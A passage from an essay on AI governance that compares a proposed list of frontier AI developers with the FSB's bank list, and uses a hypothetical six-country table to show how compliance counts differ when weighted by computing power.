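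A listing would also need to carry consequences. Banks on the FSB's list must hold more capital, and an AI list could require developers to accept outside testing before release and give evaluators a legal right to be on site. Only national authorities could impose those duties. An AI body could still publish its list while governments were passing the laws, as the FSB published its first bank list in November 2011, more than four years before the extra capital requirement began to apply. If the laws never passed, a listing might become a mark of prestige.

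### A review of six countries

A table of countries has a problem that a list of companies avoids, as the gaps in Basel III showed. Imagine six countries that have agreed to set up an authority able to stop the release of a model that fails a safety test. Country A has 70% of the world's frontier computing power, B has 20%, and C, D, E and F have 2.5% each. Reviewers then check who has done it. The result depends heavily on which country has failed:

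| Who fails | Members that comply | Computing power covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 6 (83%) | 30% |
| B | 5 of 6 (83%) | 80% |
| C | 5 of 6 (83%) | 97.5% |
| C, D, E and F | 2 of 6 (33%) | 90% |

A count of members makes the first three rows look the same, and it makes the last row look like a failure although the rules cover nine-tenths of the computing power. A press release saying that 83% of members comply would be accurate if A had done nothing. Publishing both columns would take almost no effort, and the body should commit to it before anyone knows which members will fail, because A would have good reason to object afterwards.

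The weights also depend on how computing power is assigned to countries. If A's largest developer moved 20 points of computing power to data centres in C, a count by location would show A with 50% and C with 22.5%. A's failure would then seem to leave half the world's computing power covered, although A's companies would still control 70%. Counting by the developer's home country avoids this, but it ignores any authority C has over the data centres on its territory. Bank supervisors deal with a similar overlap by making the home authority responsible for the whole group and the host authority responsible for the local subsidiary.

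Computing power is also a useful guide to dangers from the largest training runs, but it is of little use for judging the risk from a leaked or open-weight model, where Bremmer and Suleyman's argument about the worst-governed country applies. The third row of the table, with 97.5% covered, could still be the dangerous one if the model were leaked or released from C.

If the countries wanted a conditional start, they could also use the weights to decide when the rules start. A conditional start could also end the waiting over Basel III. The Paris climate agreement took effect once at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55% of emissions, had joined. If the six countries required four members and 85% of computing power, the rules would start only after A, B and two others had adopted them. Any threshold above 30% gives A a veto, and at 30% or below the rules could start with most of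 the computing power outside them.
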